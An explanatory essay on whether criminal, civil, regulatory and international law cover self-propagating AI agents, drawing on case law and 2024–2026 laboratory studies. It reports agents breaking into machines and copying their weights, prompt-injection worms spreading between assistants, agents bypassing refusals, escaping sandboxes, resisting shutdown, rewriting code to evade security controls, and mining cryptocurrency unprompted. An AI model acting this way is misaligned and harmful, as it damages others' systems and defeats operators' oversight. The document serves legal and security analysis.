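# Do existing law and cyber norms cover self-propagating AI agents?

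## Self-propagating AI agents and the rules that might apply to them

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that spreads to other computers or AI agents without a person directing each step. It combines two older technologies, the computer worm and the AI agent, and researchers have built working examples in laboratories since 2024. Legislatures and diplomats had human intruders or ordinary malicious software in mind when they wrote much of the law that might govern such agents. How far that law applies to them depends chiefly on what spreads, who can stop it and what the people involved knew.

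### Worms, agents and adaptive worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 1996, the CERT security centre at Carnegie Mellon University defined worms as "self-replicating programs that spread with no human intervention after they are started", a definition that TechTarget's *Computer worm* repeats. A United States government glossary, which IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces, adds that a worm is self-contained and spreads over networks.

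WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, shows how an ordinary worm works. Once active on a computer, it searched the network for other machines that answered requests in an old Windows file-sharing protocol, broke into them through a flaw in that protocol, and did the same from each new machine. It reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The flaw was its only way in, and a patch had been available for months, so patched machines were protected from that route.

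Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes an AI agent as a system that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. An agent combines a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with a harness, which is ordinary software that picks out the commands in the model's text, runs them on a computer and returns the results to the model. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the agent finishes the task or somebody stops it. A person may approve each command, but many harnesses let the user switch approval off.

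A worm that contains such an agent no longer needs a fixed way of breaking into machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoded logic, which a worm's author writes in advance, from generated logic, which the model works out at each target. The paper's prototype examines a machine, forms a hypothesis about its weak point, tries an attack and revises the plan if the attack fails. The weak point may be an unpatched server on one machine, a factory-set password on the next, and a password taken from the first machine on a third. The prototype could also read new security advisories and exploit flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

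A worm that can devise a different method for each target is *adaptive*. It differs from older worms partly in degree, since a programmer can give an ordinary worm a large library of attacks and let it try them all. But Guan and colleagues argue that an ordinary worm can't reinterpret ambiguous evidence or put together a new sequence of steps from what it has just found. Adapting slows the worm down, because each target takes hundreds of calls to the model. It also makes the worm harder to stop, because patching one hole blocks only one of its paths. The person who starts an adaptive worm may not know, even in outline, which machines it will enter or how, and this matters because much of the law depends on what a person knew or intended.

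### Three things that get confused

The phrase "AI worm" refers to at least two different mechanisms, and people often confuse both with a third that isn't a worm.

One is self-copying, in which an agent breaks into a machine and installs everything a new agent needs: the model's weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), the harness, and the prompt that sets the task. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had agents do this in a laboratory, and the copies then attacked other machines. The files are large, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model that copied itself, and the receiving machine needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU) to run the model. In some runs the agent, without being prompted to, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, instead of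 transferring them from its own machine.

An AI agent said to copy "itself" may install a different model or only part of its own software. The closed commercial models in the same experiments had no access to their own weights, so they broke into machines and installed a different, freely available model. The worm that Guan and colleagues built puts a full copy only on machines with a suitable GPU. On a camera or an office laptop, it installs only lightweight agent software, which sends its queries to a captured GPU elsewhere. Anyone drafting a statute against "self-replicating AI" would have to decide whether an agent that installs another company's model has replicated.

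In the other mechanism, only text spreads, and the attacker uses the model already running on the victim's side. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrates an attack on email assistants that look up old messages before drafting a new one. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction, and the assistant stores it with the rest of the user's mail. When the assistant later retrieves that email while drafting a reply, the model follows the instruction. The reply then carries private data from the mailbox and a new copy of the instruction, which the next assistant can store in turn.

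Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, applied the idea to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers with permission to execute commands and send messages. Their attack gets the assistant to copy a malicious instruction into a configuration file that loads at the start of every session, so the instruction survives a restart. The assistant then passes it on to other assistants in shared chats during ordinary conversation. The attacker needs no more access than any other member of the chat. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes malicious prompts, which spread through the connections that AI applications already have with one another, from ordinary malware, which moves between machines by exploiting networks, stealing credentials or abusing trust between systems. A program of this sort isn't "self-contained" in the sense of the government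 glossary. It also isn't obvious that anyone has broken into anything, since the assistant received a message that its owner had set it up to receive.

Finally, an agent can break into systems without copying itself. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely), but, as Air and colleagues point out, it transferred no weights and made no replica. Anthropic had earlier disclosed an espionage campaign in which, according to Guan and colleagues, its coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Break-in alone is not self-propagation, but it bears on nearly every legal question about self-propagating agents, because hacking statutes mainly forbid unauthorised entry, and a self-copying agent commits it on each machine it spreads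 to.

### Why an open-weight model escapes its developer

A company that offers a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can log those requests, refuse them, limit their number or close the account. An agent that runs on a closed model has to call those servers to produce each step, wherever its harness runs. The company can therefore cut the agent off if it notices the agent and the agent hasn't already installed another model to take over.

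An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run it without the developer's servers. The developer therefore cannot see users' requests or stop misuse by closing an account, and withdrawing the download does not affect copies people already have. The developer may have trained the model to refuse criminal tasks, but anyone with the weights can adjust them to remove that training. Air and colleagues often got past refusals just by describing the task as a security exercise. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, also notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

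Hijacking hardware removes most of the remaining ways to stop an agent. An attacker who rents a server has a contract with a cloud company, which holds payment details and can switch the machine off. An agent on hijacked machines uses its victims' processors and electricity. Each hijacked GPU can also do the reasoning for other copies of the agent, so taking one offline leaves the others working. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at the AI companies would not help stop such a worm.

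That conclusion is sound for the design they describe, with two reservations. Their main trials ran the model on a shared pool of processors, and they tested its installation on captured GPUs separately. Suitable targets are also scarce. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have the required GPUs, and that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. This scarcity slows an outbreak but doesn't give the developer a way to end it.

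### Four fact patterns

Testing a legal rule requires more specific facts than "an AI worm attacks." The four hypothetical cases below differ mainly in what the people behind the agent wanted and whether anyone can stop it.

*Deliberate release.* A man downloads an open-weight model, installs it on a rented server and instructs it to break into every computer it can reach, copy itself there and encrypt the files for ransom. He writes no attack code and chooses no targets. Within a week the agent has entered the networks of a hospital, a school district and a parts manufacturer, each by a different route, and its copies there are attacking other networks.

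*Test escape.* An AI developer runs a security exercise in which its newest model, acting as an agent, attacks dummy machines on a network that its engineers believe is sealed. They have misconfigured one gateway. The agent goes through it, breaks into the servers of a company outside the exercise, installs copies of its own software there and continues the task. Nobody told it to leave the test network, and the developer discovers the intrusion in its own logs two days later.

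*Delegated task.* The owner of a small shop asks the AI assistant on her laptop to find cheaper suppliers through a trade association's group chat. A stranger has posted a message there that leads the assistant to write a malicious instruction into its own settings. From then on, the assistant includes the instruction with its ordinary replies to other members' assistants, and every assistant that adopts it sends its user's passwords to the stranger. The shop owner didn't ask for anything unlawful and doesn't notice what her assistant is doing.

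*Ownerless spread.* Copies of an agent run on several hundred hijacked servers in thirty countries. Each copy has its own open-weight model, searches for new machines and changes its methods when owners fix the weaknesses it exploited. Investigators cannot find out who released the first copy, and even that person could not recall the others. When an owner wipes a server, a copy in another country breaks in again.

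Deliberate release worries practitioners most. The experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about agents running wild. A test escape requires only an assigned goal and a gap in containment. It doesn't depend on the agent trying to replicate spontaneously, and Air and colleagues report that the British government's AI Security Institute had seen no such attempts in its evaluations. The delegated task closely follows the AgentWorm experiments. In a variant where no outsider is involved, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent spreads to other people's machines because more machines would help.

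Of the four, ownerless spread is the furthest from anything shown in a laboratory, but any of the other three could become ownerless if the copies keep running after whoever started them loses control. AISI, the same British institute, warns that the risks of autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse if they occur.

### Four bodies of rules

Criminal hacking statutes forbid people and companies to enter or damage computers without permission. A prosecutor has to prove both a prohibited act and the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The US federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which a jury convicted the author of the 1988 Morris worm. Software cannot stand trial, so if an agent performs the act, the prosecutor still needs a person or company with the required state of mind.

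Civil liability requires a person or company legally responsible for a loss to compensate whoever suffered it. The victim brings the claim and usually faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor. The victim often does not have to prove intent. Carelessness is enough for negligence, and strict liability does not require even that.

Regulatory duties require businesses to take precautions, such as testing, security measures and incident reports, before anyone is harmed. In this field, they apply mostly to businesses that develop, sell or operate AI systems or networks. A regulator can fine a company for missing safeguards even if no agent has escaped. These duties are new for AI. According to the IISD summary, risk management practices are beginning to become legal requirements, but only in a small number of regulatory regimes.

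International law binds states and limits what they may do to one another through computers and what they may knowingly allow others to do from their territory. Cyber norms are voluntary standards of state behaviour agreed at the United Nations, and a government can disregard them without breaking the law. Neither gives a hospital a claim against someone who encrypts its files, though either may affect what that person's government ought to do in response.

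A single event can fall under all of these rules. After the test escape, a prosecutor would want to know what the engineers knew about the gateway, and the company whose servers the agent entered would want to recover the cost of cleaning them. A regulator would check whether the developer had met its testing and reporting duties, even if that company had lost nothing. If the servers were in another country, that country's government might ask the developer's government what it had known and what it did once it found out.

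## How to tell whether the law has a gap

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other companies' systems. According to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, hacking laws were written for a human intruder who acts with intent, and no settled rule makes the developer responsible for what its agent did. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, an adviser at a security company argues that hacking laws apply whether a person or a program breaks in, and that the organisation that set the agent up remains accountable. Both articles treat the break-in as the sort of thing the law forbids, and both find the difficulty in intent. They disagree about whether to call that difficulty a gap, a word people use for at least five different problems.

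### Five kinds of gap

A *coverage gap* exists when no rule forbids the conduct or makes anyone liable for it. Suppose a country punishes theft, fraud and vandalism but has no computer crime statute, and someone there releases an agent that copies itself onto strangers' machines and reads their files without taking or damaging anything. Proving the gap requires checking every offence and civil claim and finding that none applies. Closing it requires a new rule, but criminal statutes generally don't apply to earlier conduct, so a new offence would come too late for the case that prompted it.

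In a *responsibility gap*, a rule forbids the conduct, but no person or company meets its conditions for liability. The test escape may be an example. If the statute punishes only people who know that they lack permission to enter a computer, the engineers who thought their network was sealed have not committed the offence, and the agent can't stand trial. Unauthorised entry is already forbidden, so to close the gap the legislature would have to punish carelessness as well as knowledge, or make the developer liable regardless of what it knew. Showing that such a gap exists requires facts about what each person involved did, knew and could have foreseen.

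Suppose instead that the man who released the ransom-seeking agent wipes his rented server before the police find it. This is a *proof gap*, where someone is responsible in principle but nobody can prove the required facts. A harsher penalty wouldn't help convict him, though better records might. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related problem, the "legal attribution gap". For each act of an agent, a court may have to establish whom the agent acted for, whether that person had authority to do the act, and who is liable for any loss. The paper argues that current technical protocols and legal processes can't supply those answers as fast as agents act. That is a reason to require logs and ways of tying an agent to its operator, rather than to create new offences.

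A *remedy gap* exists when a victim can show who is responsible but nobody compensates the loss. The hospital would face one if it sued the same man and found that he owned nothing. The evidence for this gap is in the defendant's bank accounts and insurance policies. The usual fixes are compulsory insurance, a compensation fund or a claim against somebody with more money.

An *enforcement gap* exists when the rule applies but no authority has the power, reach or speed to act on it. Two British police leaders claimed such a gap in July 2026. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they said the prosecution over the hacking of Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, showed the need for new Cybercrime Risk Orders. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the orders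 would control the behaviour of cyber criminals, and that the same plan would let police search people they believe are hiding evidence for a suspect. The prosecution shows that Britain already had an offence to charge. To support their claim, the police have to show what they tried to do, or would have tried, and which missing power stopped them.

### The human comparison

The human comparison tests whether the law would cover the same conduct if a person had done it by hand. If the law would apply to that person but not to anyone behind the agent, the difference comes from the agent, and there is a case for a rule about AI. If the law wouldn't apply to the person either, there may still be a gap, but it isn't specific to AI, and a statute limited to AI would leave part of it open.

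Plenty of human conduct goes unpunished. People who hack through a chain of proxies often escape punishment because nobody can identify them. A technician who mistypes an address and logs into the wrong company's server has usually committed no hacking offence, since he didn't know he lacked permission. Anyone who sees a gap in the law because an agent's mistake can't be punished, or its operator can't be found, needs to explain why the agent's case is worse than these.

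The comparison also depends on which person one imagines. The Next Web article says that the law would be clear if a person had carried out the 2026 intrusions. It is clear for someone who breaks in deliberately, but less clear for a security contractor who passes through a misconfigured gateway, sincerely believing that everything he can reach is part of the exercise. He might well be innocent. If he realised that he had left the exercise and carried on, he would probably be guilty, though his employer might not be. So it makes sense to make the comparison twice, once with a person who knows he has left the exercise and once with a person who doesn't. Replacing the contractor with software makes a legal difference chiefly in the first case, because it removes a person who could probably have been convicted.

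### A procedure and a scale of evidence

Anyone who claims the law has a gap should start with a scenario that could happen and say how close it is to events that have happened. They should then apply every available rule, since conduct outside the hacking statute may still be extortion, criminal damage, negligence or a breach of a regulator's requirements. They should also look for decisions by courts or prosecutors on similar facts. If a decision went against the victim, they should ask whether a higher court could read the existing words differently. Interpretation is often quicker than legislation, and it can settle the current case.

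The evidence for a gap comes in roughly four strengths, from weakest to strongest:

1. A hypothetical. It can expose a weakness that nobody had noticed, but its author chooses the facts and also predicts what the court would do with them.
2. Disagreement among lawyers who have studied the rule. This shows that the answer is uncertain, which is less than showing that the answer is no. The exchange between The Next Web and TechRadar falls short even of this, because neither article is a lawyer's analysis.
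3. A dismissal or an acquittal. Now the facts are real and somebody with authority has decided. Much depends on who decided and why: an appeal court's ruling on the meaning of a statute counts for more than a prosecutor's opinion, and an acquittal because the jury disbelieved a witness counts for nothing.
4. Repeated failures on the same legal ground that neither the higher courts nor the legislature correct.

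The law has no gap if a court has already held someone responsible on materially similar facts, or if another rule covers the conduct. A claim that the evidence is missing fails when someone produces the logs. A gap is not specific to AI if a person who did the same thing with the same knowledge would also have avoided responsibility.

### Three decided cases

The House of Lords case *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988) shows a clear gap in criminal law. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Gold and Schifreen used other people's customer numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, a database service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on other people's accounts, mostly to show off their skill. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, and a jury convicted them in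 1986.

A forger must make a "false instrument", and the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 defined an instrument to include a disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored". Apparently nobody at the trial asked what the instrument was until the judge did, at the close of the prosecution's case. The prosecution eventually settled on the part of the Prestel computer that held the number and password while checking them. The Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that to record or store something is to keep it for an appreciable time in order to retrieve it later, whereas Prestel held the password for a moment and then wiped it. The Court of Appeal had already quashed the convictions, calling the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act that did not fit them. It added that gaining access by a trick was not a criminal offence, and that the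 legislature could make it one.

Five days after the Lords' ruling, a minister told Parliament that the government would wait for a report from the Law Commission, the official law reform body, before deciding whether to legislate (Hansard, 1988). Parliament then passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which protects computer material against unauthorised access and modification. Neither court had to resolve a dispute about the facts, and their rulings left no reading of the forgery statute under which the convictions could have been upheld. They did not decide whether British Telecom could have sued. The case also does not support any claim about machines acting on their own, because both men did everything by hand.

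The ILOVEYOU worm, a less clear-cut example, spread by email from 4 May 2000 and caused damage estimated at the time at up to $10 billion. Internet providers traced it to a telephone line in the Manila apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computing student, who acknowledged that he might have released it by accident. *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* (CBS News) reports that the Philippines had no statute specifically against computer crime until June of that year, and the new law could not apply to what had happened in May. *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000) reported that a bill had been before the Philippine Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it.

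Investigators settled on an older law, a 1998 statute on the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords. The country's chief state counsel advised that it did not apply, because it did not mention hacking and because hackers aim to destroy files, not to defraud. Prosecutors dismissed the charges in August after finding that the statute did not cover hacking and that there was too little evidence for a separate theft charge.

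The Love Bug case is weaker evidence of a gap than Gold and Schifreen's, because no court ruled on the statute and the advice that it did not apply is open to question. Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules* notes that the worm tried to steal passwords, which were among the things the 1998 law dealt with. According to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*, the investigators asked for the charges to be revived because, they said, prosecutors had ignored the use of the virus to break into computers. Even a hacking statute in force that May might not have produced a conviction, because a raid on the apartment had turned up 17 diskettes but no computer or modem. Criminal law can reach worms, since an American jury had convicted the Morris worm's creator a decade earlier. A later Philippine statute, reproduced by UNODC, the United Nations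 crime office, expressly covers the introduction or transmission of viruses.

A gap seemed to open in British law in November 2005 and closed six months later. David Lennon, 16, had lost his job at the insurer Domestic & General. He used a program called Avalanche, set to "mail until stopped", to flood the company's servers with emails, most of them in the name of its human resources manager. The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) gives the number as half a million in some passages and five million in another. Prosecutors charged him under the 1990 Act with unauthorised modification of a computer. His lawyer argued that a mail server exists to receive mail, so the company had consented to each message. A district judge agreed and dismissed the case, saying the offence was meant for viruses, worms and similar malicious material. SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks*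 reports that the legal and popular press attacked the ruling.

The High Court reversed the ruling in May 2006. It reasoned that a householder consents to callers walking up the path, but not to burglars doing so or to strangers choking the letter box with rubbish. The owner of a mail server likewise consents to messages sent to communicate, but not to a flood meant to stop the server working. Lennon could have tested this by asking the company in advance whether he might send half a million emails. The defence objected that nobody could say at which message consent ended, which would make the offence unfairly uncertain. The court answered that every message was unauthorised because he had intended the flood from the start. Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew, according to Pinsent Masons' *denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

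Fafinski (2007), in *Cyber crime*, still read the case as a sign that the Act could not keep pace with technology. He has a point, since it took an appeal to bring a common form of attack within the statute. But the case ended in a conviction under the existing wording, which is hard to reconcile with a gap in coverage.

Interpretation saved the prosecution of Lennon but not that of Gold and Schifreen, largely because of the wording of the statutes. "Consent" has always had unspoken limits, which judges could illustrate with everyday examples such as front paths and letter boxes. The ordinary meaning of "recorded or stored" excluded the Prestel password. Hacking statutes that depend on consent or authority may therefore extend quite easily to AI agents, including the assistants in the delegated task, which accept messages because their owners set them up to do so. But where a statute requires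 that the defendant *knew* something, interpreting the word "consent" cannot establish that knowledge. The High Court sent Lennon's case back for the lower court to decide whether he knew that he lacked consent.

None of the three cases involved repeated failures that nobody corrected. Britain legislated about two years after the Lords' ruling and the Philippines about a month after the worm, but neither new law could be applied to the people whose conduct had prompted it. A legislature that waits for the best evidence of a coverage gap therefore accepts at least one unpunished incident. That was tolerable for Prestel, but it might not be for agents that spread without an owner, because the first incident could be very hard to stop. A hypothetical case can therefore sometimes justify legislation, even though it is poor evidence of what a court would decide.

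### A gap argued from hypotheticals

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) bases its argument that the law has a gap on imagined scenarios, some of them close to real events. The scenarios centre on an AI agent that splits a crime into errands and hires people on online job platforms to do them. One worker buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage space, look up the location of a big sporting event and buy tickets. None of them knows that the errands are preparation for a terrorist attack.

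English law can deal with this when the planner is human. In an old case that Krook retells, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted the man of murder because he had acted through an innocent agent. Workers who know nothing of the crime go free whether a person or a program hired them, so their innocence isn't a gap peculiar to AI. But when the planner is a program, there may be no planner whom a court can convict. If the user ordered the crime, the court can treat the user as the planner, and Krook agrees that such a case is straightforward. It is harder when the user asked for something lawful, such as making money, and the agent resorted to a crime.

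Krook's count of who would be criminally liable makes the gap in the law look larger than it is. He sets out five scenarios and asks whether each of four parties (user, agent, developer and hired worker) would be liable. Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one as clearly liable, ten as depending on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine as not liable. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, once in each scenario, and a tool's lack of liability is not a gap in the law. Another is a user whom nobody can identify, which is a problem of proof that also arises with human criminals. The remaining three are the user and the developer of an agent that goes beyond lawful instructions and, apparently, the developer in a scenario where many agents interact. The totals also count parties rather than crimes, so a party can be counted as not liable even when the user who ordered the crime is guilty.

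The remaining cases, which resemble the test escape and the version of the delegated task with no outsider involved, could well be responsibility gaps in criminal law. But Krook reaches that conclusion partly by assuming the developer did not foresee the agent's behaviour. He also reports that an Alibaba agent hijacked computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Each published incident like this makes it harder for later developers to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable, which matters wherever recklessness or negligence is enough for liability.

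### The law of the horse

Krook wants new liability rules for AI. Lawyers have argued since the early days of the web about whether a new technology needs its own law. Frank Easterbrook, a United States appeals court judge, thought it did not. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he pointed out that many lawsuits involve horses being sold, raced or kicking people. A course on these cases would teach little about the law of sales or accidents, and a lawyer who knew that law could handle the cases without the course. He recommended applying general law to the internet in the same way, and warned that legislators often make mistakes when a technology is changing fast. He still supported some reform, favouring clearer rules and new property rights where none existed.

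The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that there was something general to learn from the internet. Behaviour depends on law, social norms, prices and the design of the surrounding world, which online is software. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop partly because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. A website operator in the 1990s could not see that, so the ban protected children less online even though its wording had not changed.

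Lennon's case supports Easterbrook on coverage, since the court solved a problem about mail servers with ordinary ideas about consent. Gold and Schifreen's case shows the limit of that approach, because the general law of forgery did not cover what they had done and Parliament had to create an offence about computers. Lessig's point matters more for proof and enforcement. Hacking statutes have relied on unstated facts, for instance that an intrusion usually has an intruder who knows roughly which systems he is attacking. An adaptive agent can change those facts while every word of the statute still applies, so reading the statute is not enough to show that the law works.

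### What prosecution counts can show

The small number of hacking prosecutions looks like evidence of a gap. Britain has published more figures than most countries, and they are low. Hansard's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* gives 4, 7, 8 and 4 prosecutions in England and Wales from 1991 to 1994, excluding minor access offences that the statistics could not separate from others. Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* lists between 10 and 57 a year from 2003 to 2015, and The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) counts 422 over about a decade. The Attorney General's Office's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that 992 offences under the Act reached a first hearing between April 2020 and March 2025. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because one defendant may face several charges.

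Few reported hacking offences lead to a prosecution. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* reports a law firm's comparison of prosecutions with 17,600 recorded cases. A missing offence would explain such a ratio, but so would several other things. Police may never identify the hacker, or may find him in a country that won't extradite him. They may also be short of staff. TechRadar's *UK government wants to ban ransomware payouts but offers no extra policing* cites another law firm's finding that reports of fraud and computer misuse had risen by 88 per cent since 2020, while the number of staff handling them rose by 31 per cent. Prosecutors may also prefer to charge fraud or blackmail, which a count of Computer Misuse Act cases would miss. British law has no offence called "cyber crime", as the Ministry of Justice's *Cybercrime* (2025) points out,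 so any total depends on which offences the person counting includes.

The figures are some evidence that the wording of the Computer Misuse Act was not the main obstacle. Nearly 90 per cent of prosecutions in 2018 ended in conviction, according to The Register, although prosecutors tend to pick cases they expect to win. The Open Rights Group's list shows prosecutions rising from 11 in 2011 to 55 in 2013, though Parliament did not change the Act's offences in between. A statute's age is also a poor sign of a gap. In *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue*, Holmes notes that only 0.5 per cent of the UK had access to the internet when the Act was passed in 1990, and he thinks that is reason enough to change it. But the defect he wants to fix is that the Act covers too much, because it also criminalises legitimate security research.

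Politicians and scholars in the United States argued for years over whether the CFAA deters hackers. *Cybercrime Litigation*, which calls itself the first comprehensive empirical study of lawsuits and prosecutions under the statute, says they argued from rival narratives, "not from data". Inferring a gap in the law from the absence of charges after the 2026 breaches would be a similar mistake, because prosecutors may have lacked an offence, a suspect with the required state of mind, or the wish to bring a case. It would be more useful to know how often investigators had a suspect and the evidence but prosecutors declined to charge because no offence fitted, but none of the British counts includes this.

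## What laboratory experiments show about self-propagating agents

A laboratory experiment can establish facts that a court would need in a case about a self-propagating agent, though it can't show how the court would treat the agent. If the agent spread without anyone directing its steps, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that a person intended any particular break-in. If nobody could switch it off, an order to stop it would be useless, however clear the law is. Published experiments, like published incidents, can also help show that the harm was foreseeable, though what a defendant must foresee depends on the kind of lawsuit.

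### Early tests of copying

In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, a harness and instructions to copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, over ten trials Meta's model produced a separate, working copy 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's 90 per cent. In one scenario, the model was to copy itself if it detected that somebody was about to shut it down. In another, each copy had to make a further copy. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts without help, sometimes by killing other programs or restarting the machine. A larger Fudan study in 2025 reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves.

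The headlines overstated these results. The models were following the researchers' instructions, as BGR stresses, and Guan and colleagues point out that studies of this kind did not test whether an agent could spread by breaking into varied machines. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the models copied themselves to other file systems. It argues that this fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

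AISI reached a more cautious conclusion in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covered obtaining resources and a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. The five leading models it tested succeeded at many of the components, but AISI concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. A developer whose agent escaped that year could have cited this government institute's finding in its defence, though the experiments of 2026 make that defence much weaker.

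### Agents that break in and copy themselves

In experiments by Air and colleagues, the models also had to break into the target systems through weaknesses in web applications. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models copied themselves, the smaller in 33 per cent of attempts and the larger in 6 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, but it installed Qwen's weights instead of its own. One expert told Live Science that the figure for Anthropic's best models had been 6 per cent a year earlier. Others objected that the researchers had told the models to replicate, supplied the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems.

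Guan and colleagues ran a longer test on a more varied network, an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. They planted at least one weakness on each machine, of a kind common in real companies, either a published software flaw or a mistake such as a factory-set password. They started one agent on one machine, told it nothing about the network and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

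On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy on 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains ran to seven generations, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the machines. Only 44 per cent of break-in attempts succeeded, and most failures came from faulty attack code. The worm still spread because other copies kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The agent also took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three further machines, whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training.

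The claim that such a worm can run on stolen computing power depends on the smaller, separate test with captured GPUs. In that test, the worm installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent).

These trials are the best evidence so far that a worm can spread without human direction. The researchers wrote the harness, including ready-made tools for installing copies, but they did not choose the agent's targets or attacks once it was running. The evidence that nobody could switch it off is weaker, because Guan and colleagues infer this from the design. The main trials measured how the worm spread and did not test whether it could survive a shutdown attempt. The network also had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no staff defending it.

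The agent also rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around local security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore did not trust its logs and checked each machine independently. An investigator would have the same problem, so a legal duty to keep logs would help only if they were stored where the agent couldn't reach them.

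For the same reason, the researchers put every containment barrier outside the machines running the agent. They also recommend that independent experts review the containment plans for such research. A developer that relies on barriers inside a test machine now goes against published advice, which would make its precautions harder to defend if an agent escaped during a test.

### Spread through ordinary messages

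AgentWorm is closer to real conditions in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw assistants in their default configuration. They ran 2,250 trials on isolated private networks, testing five underlying models, three routes for delivering the malicious instruction and three actions it told the assistant to take. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of trials overall, and in 82 per cent when the instruction came in an add-on from a public marketplace. It spread from one assistant to the next for up to five steps. The spread stopped mainly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on. An adapted version infected Hermes Agent, an independently developed assistant, at comparable rates.

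OpenClaw already has an optional sandbox, which stopped the attack completely in the experiments. But in all the public configurations the researchers examined, the controls that could break the cycle were off. These findings would help someone argue that the harm was foreseeable and that an easy precaution existed. They don't settle whether the shop owner in the delegated task should have turned the sandbox on or the software's developers should have made it the default.

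After the first message, the attack spread without anyone directing it. In one version, the attacker could still direct what the infected assistants did, because they fetched new instructions from an address the attacker controlled. So the delegated task usually involves a person who wants the harm and may be guilty of an ordinary hacking offence. The experiments also give little support to the idea that such a worm would be unstoppable, because each owner controls the computer her assistant runs on.

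An agent can also turn to self-replicating malware without an outsider's involvement. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite a shared piece of software in a different programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic said it had designed the test to mirror behaviour already seen in real use.

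The job was lawful and routine, so this is the closest laboratory evidence for the version of the delegated task that involves no outsider. However, Anthropic created the conflict on purpose, and the agents targeted each other. The result makes it harder for a developer to call such conduct unimaginable, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent working for a shopkeeper would attack a stranger's computer.

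### Worms on cheap devices

AI agents could spread without an owner more easily if they did not need powerful GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could spread across cheap household devices. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split one model across them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives their combined speed as 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a 500-token answer takes more than 20 minutes, and an agent that needed hundreds of answers for each target would spend days on each one. In a separate test, a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware.

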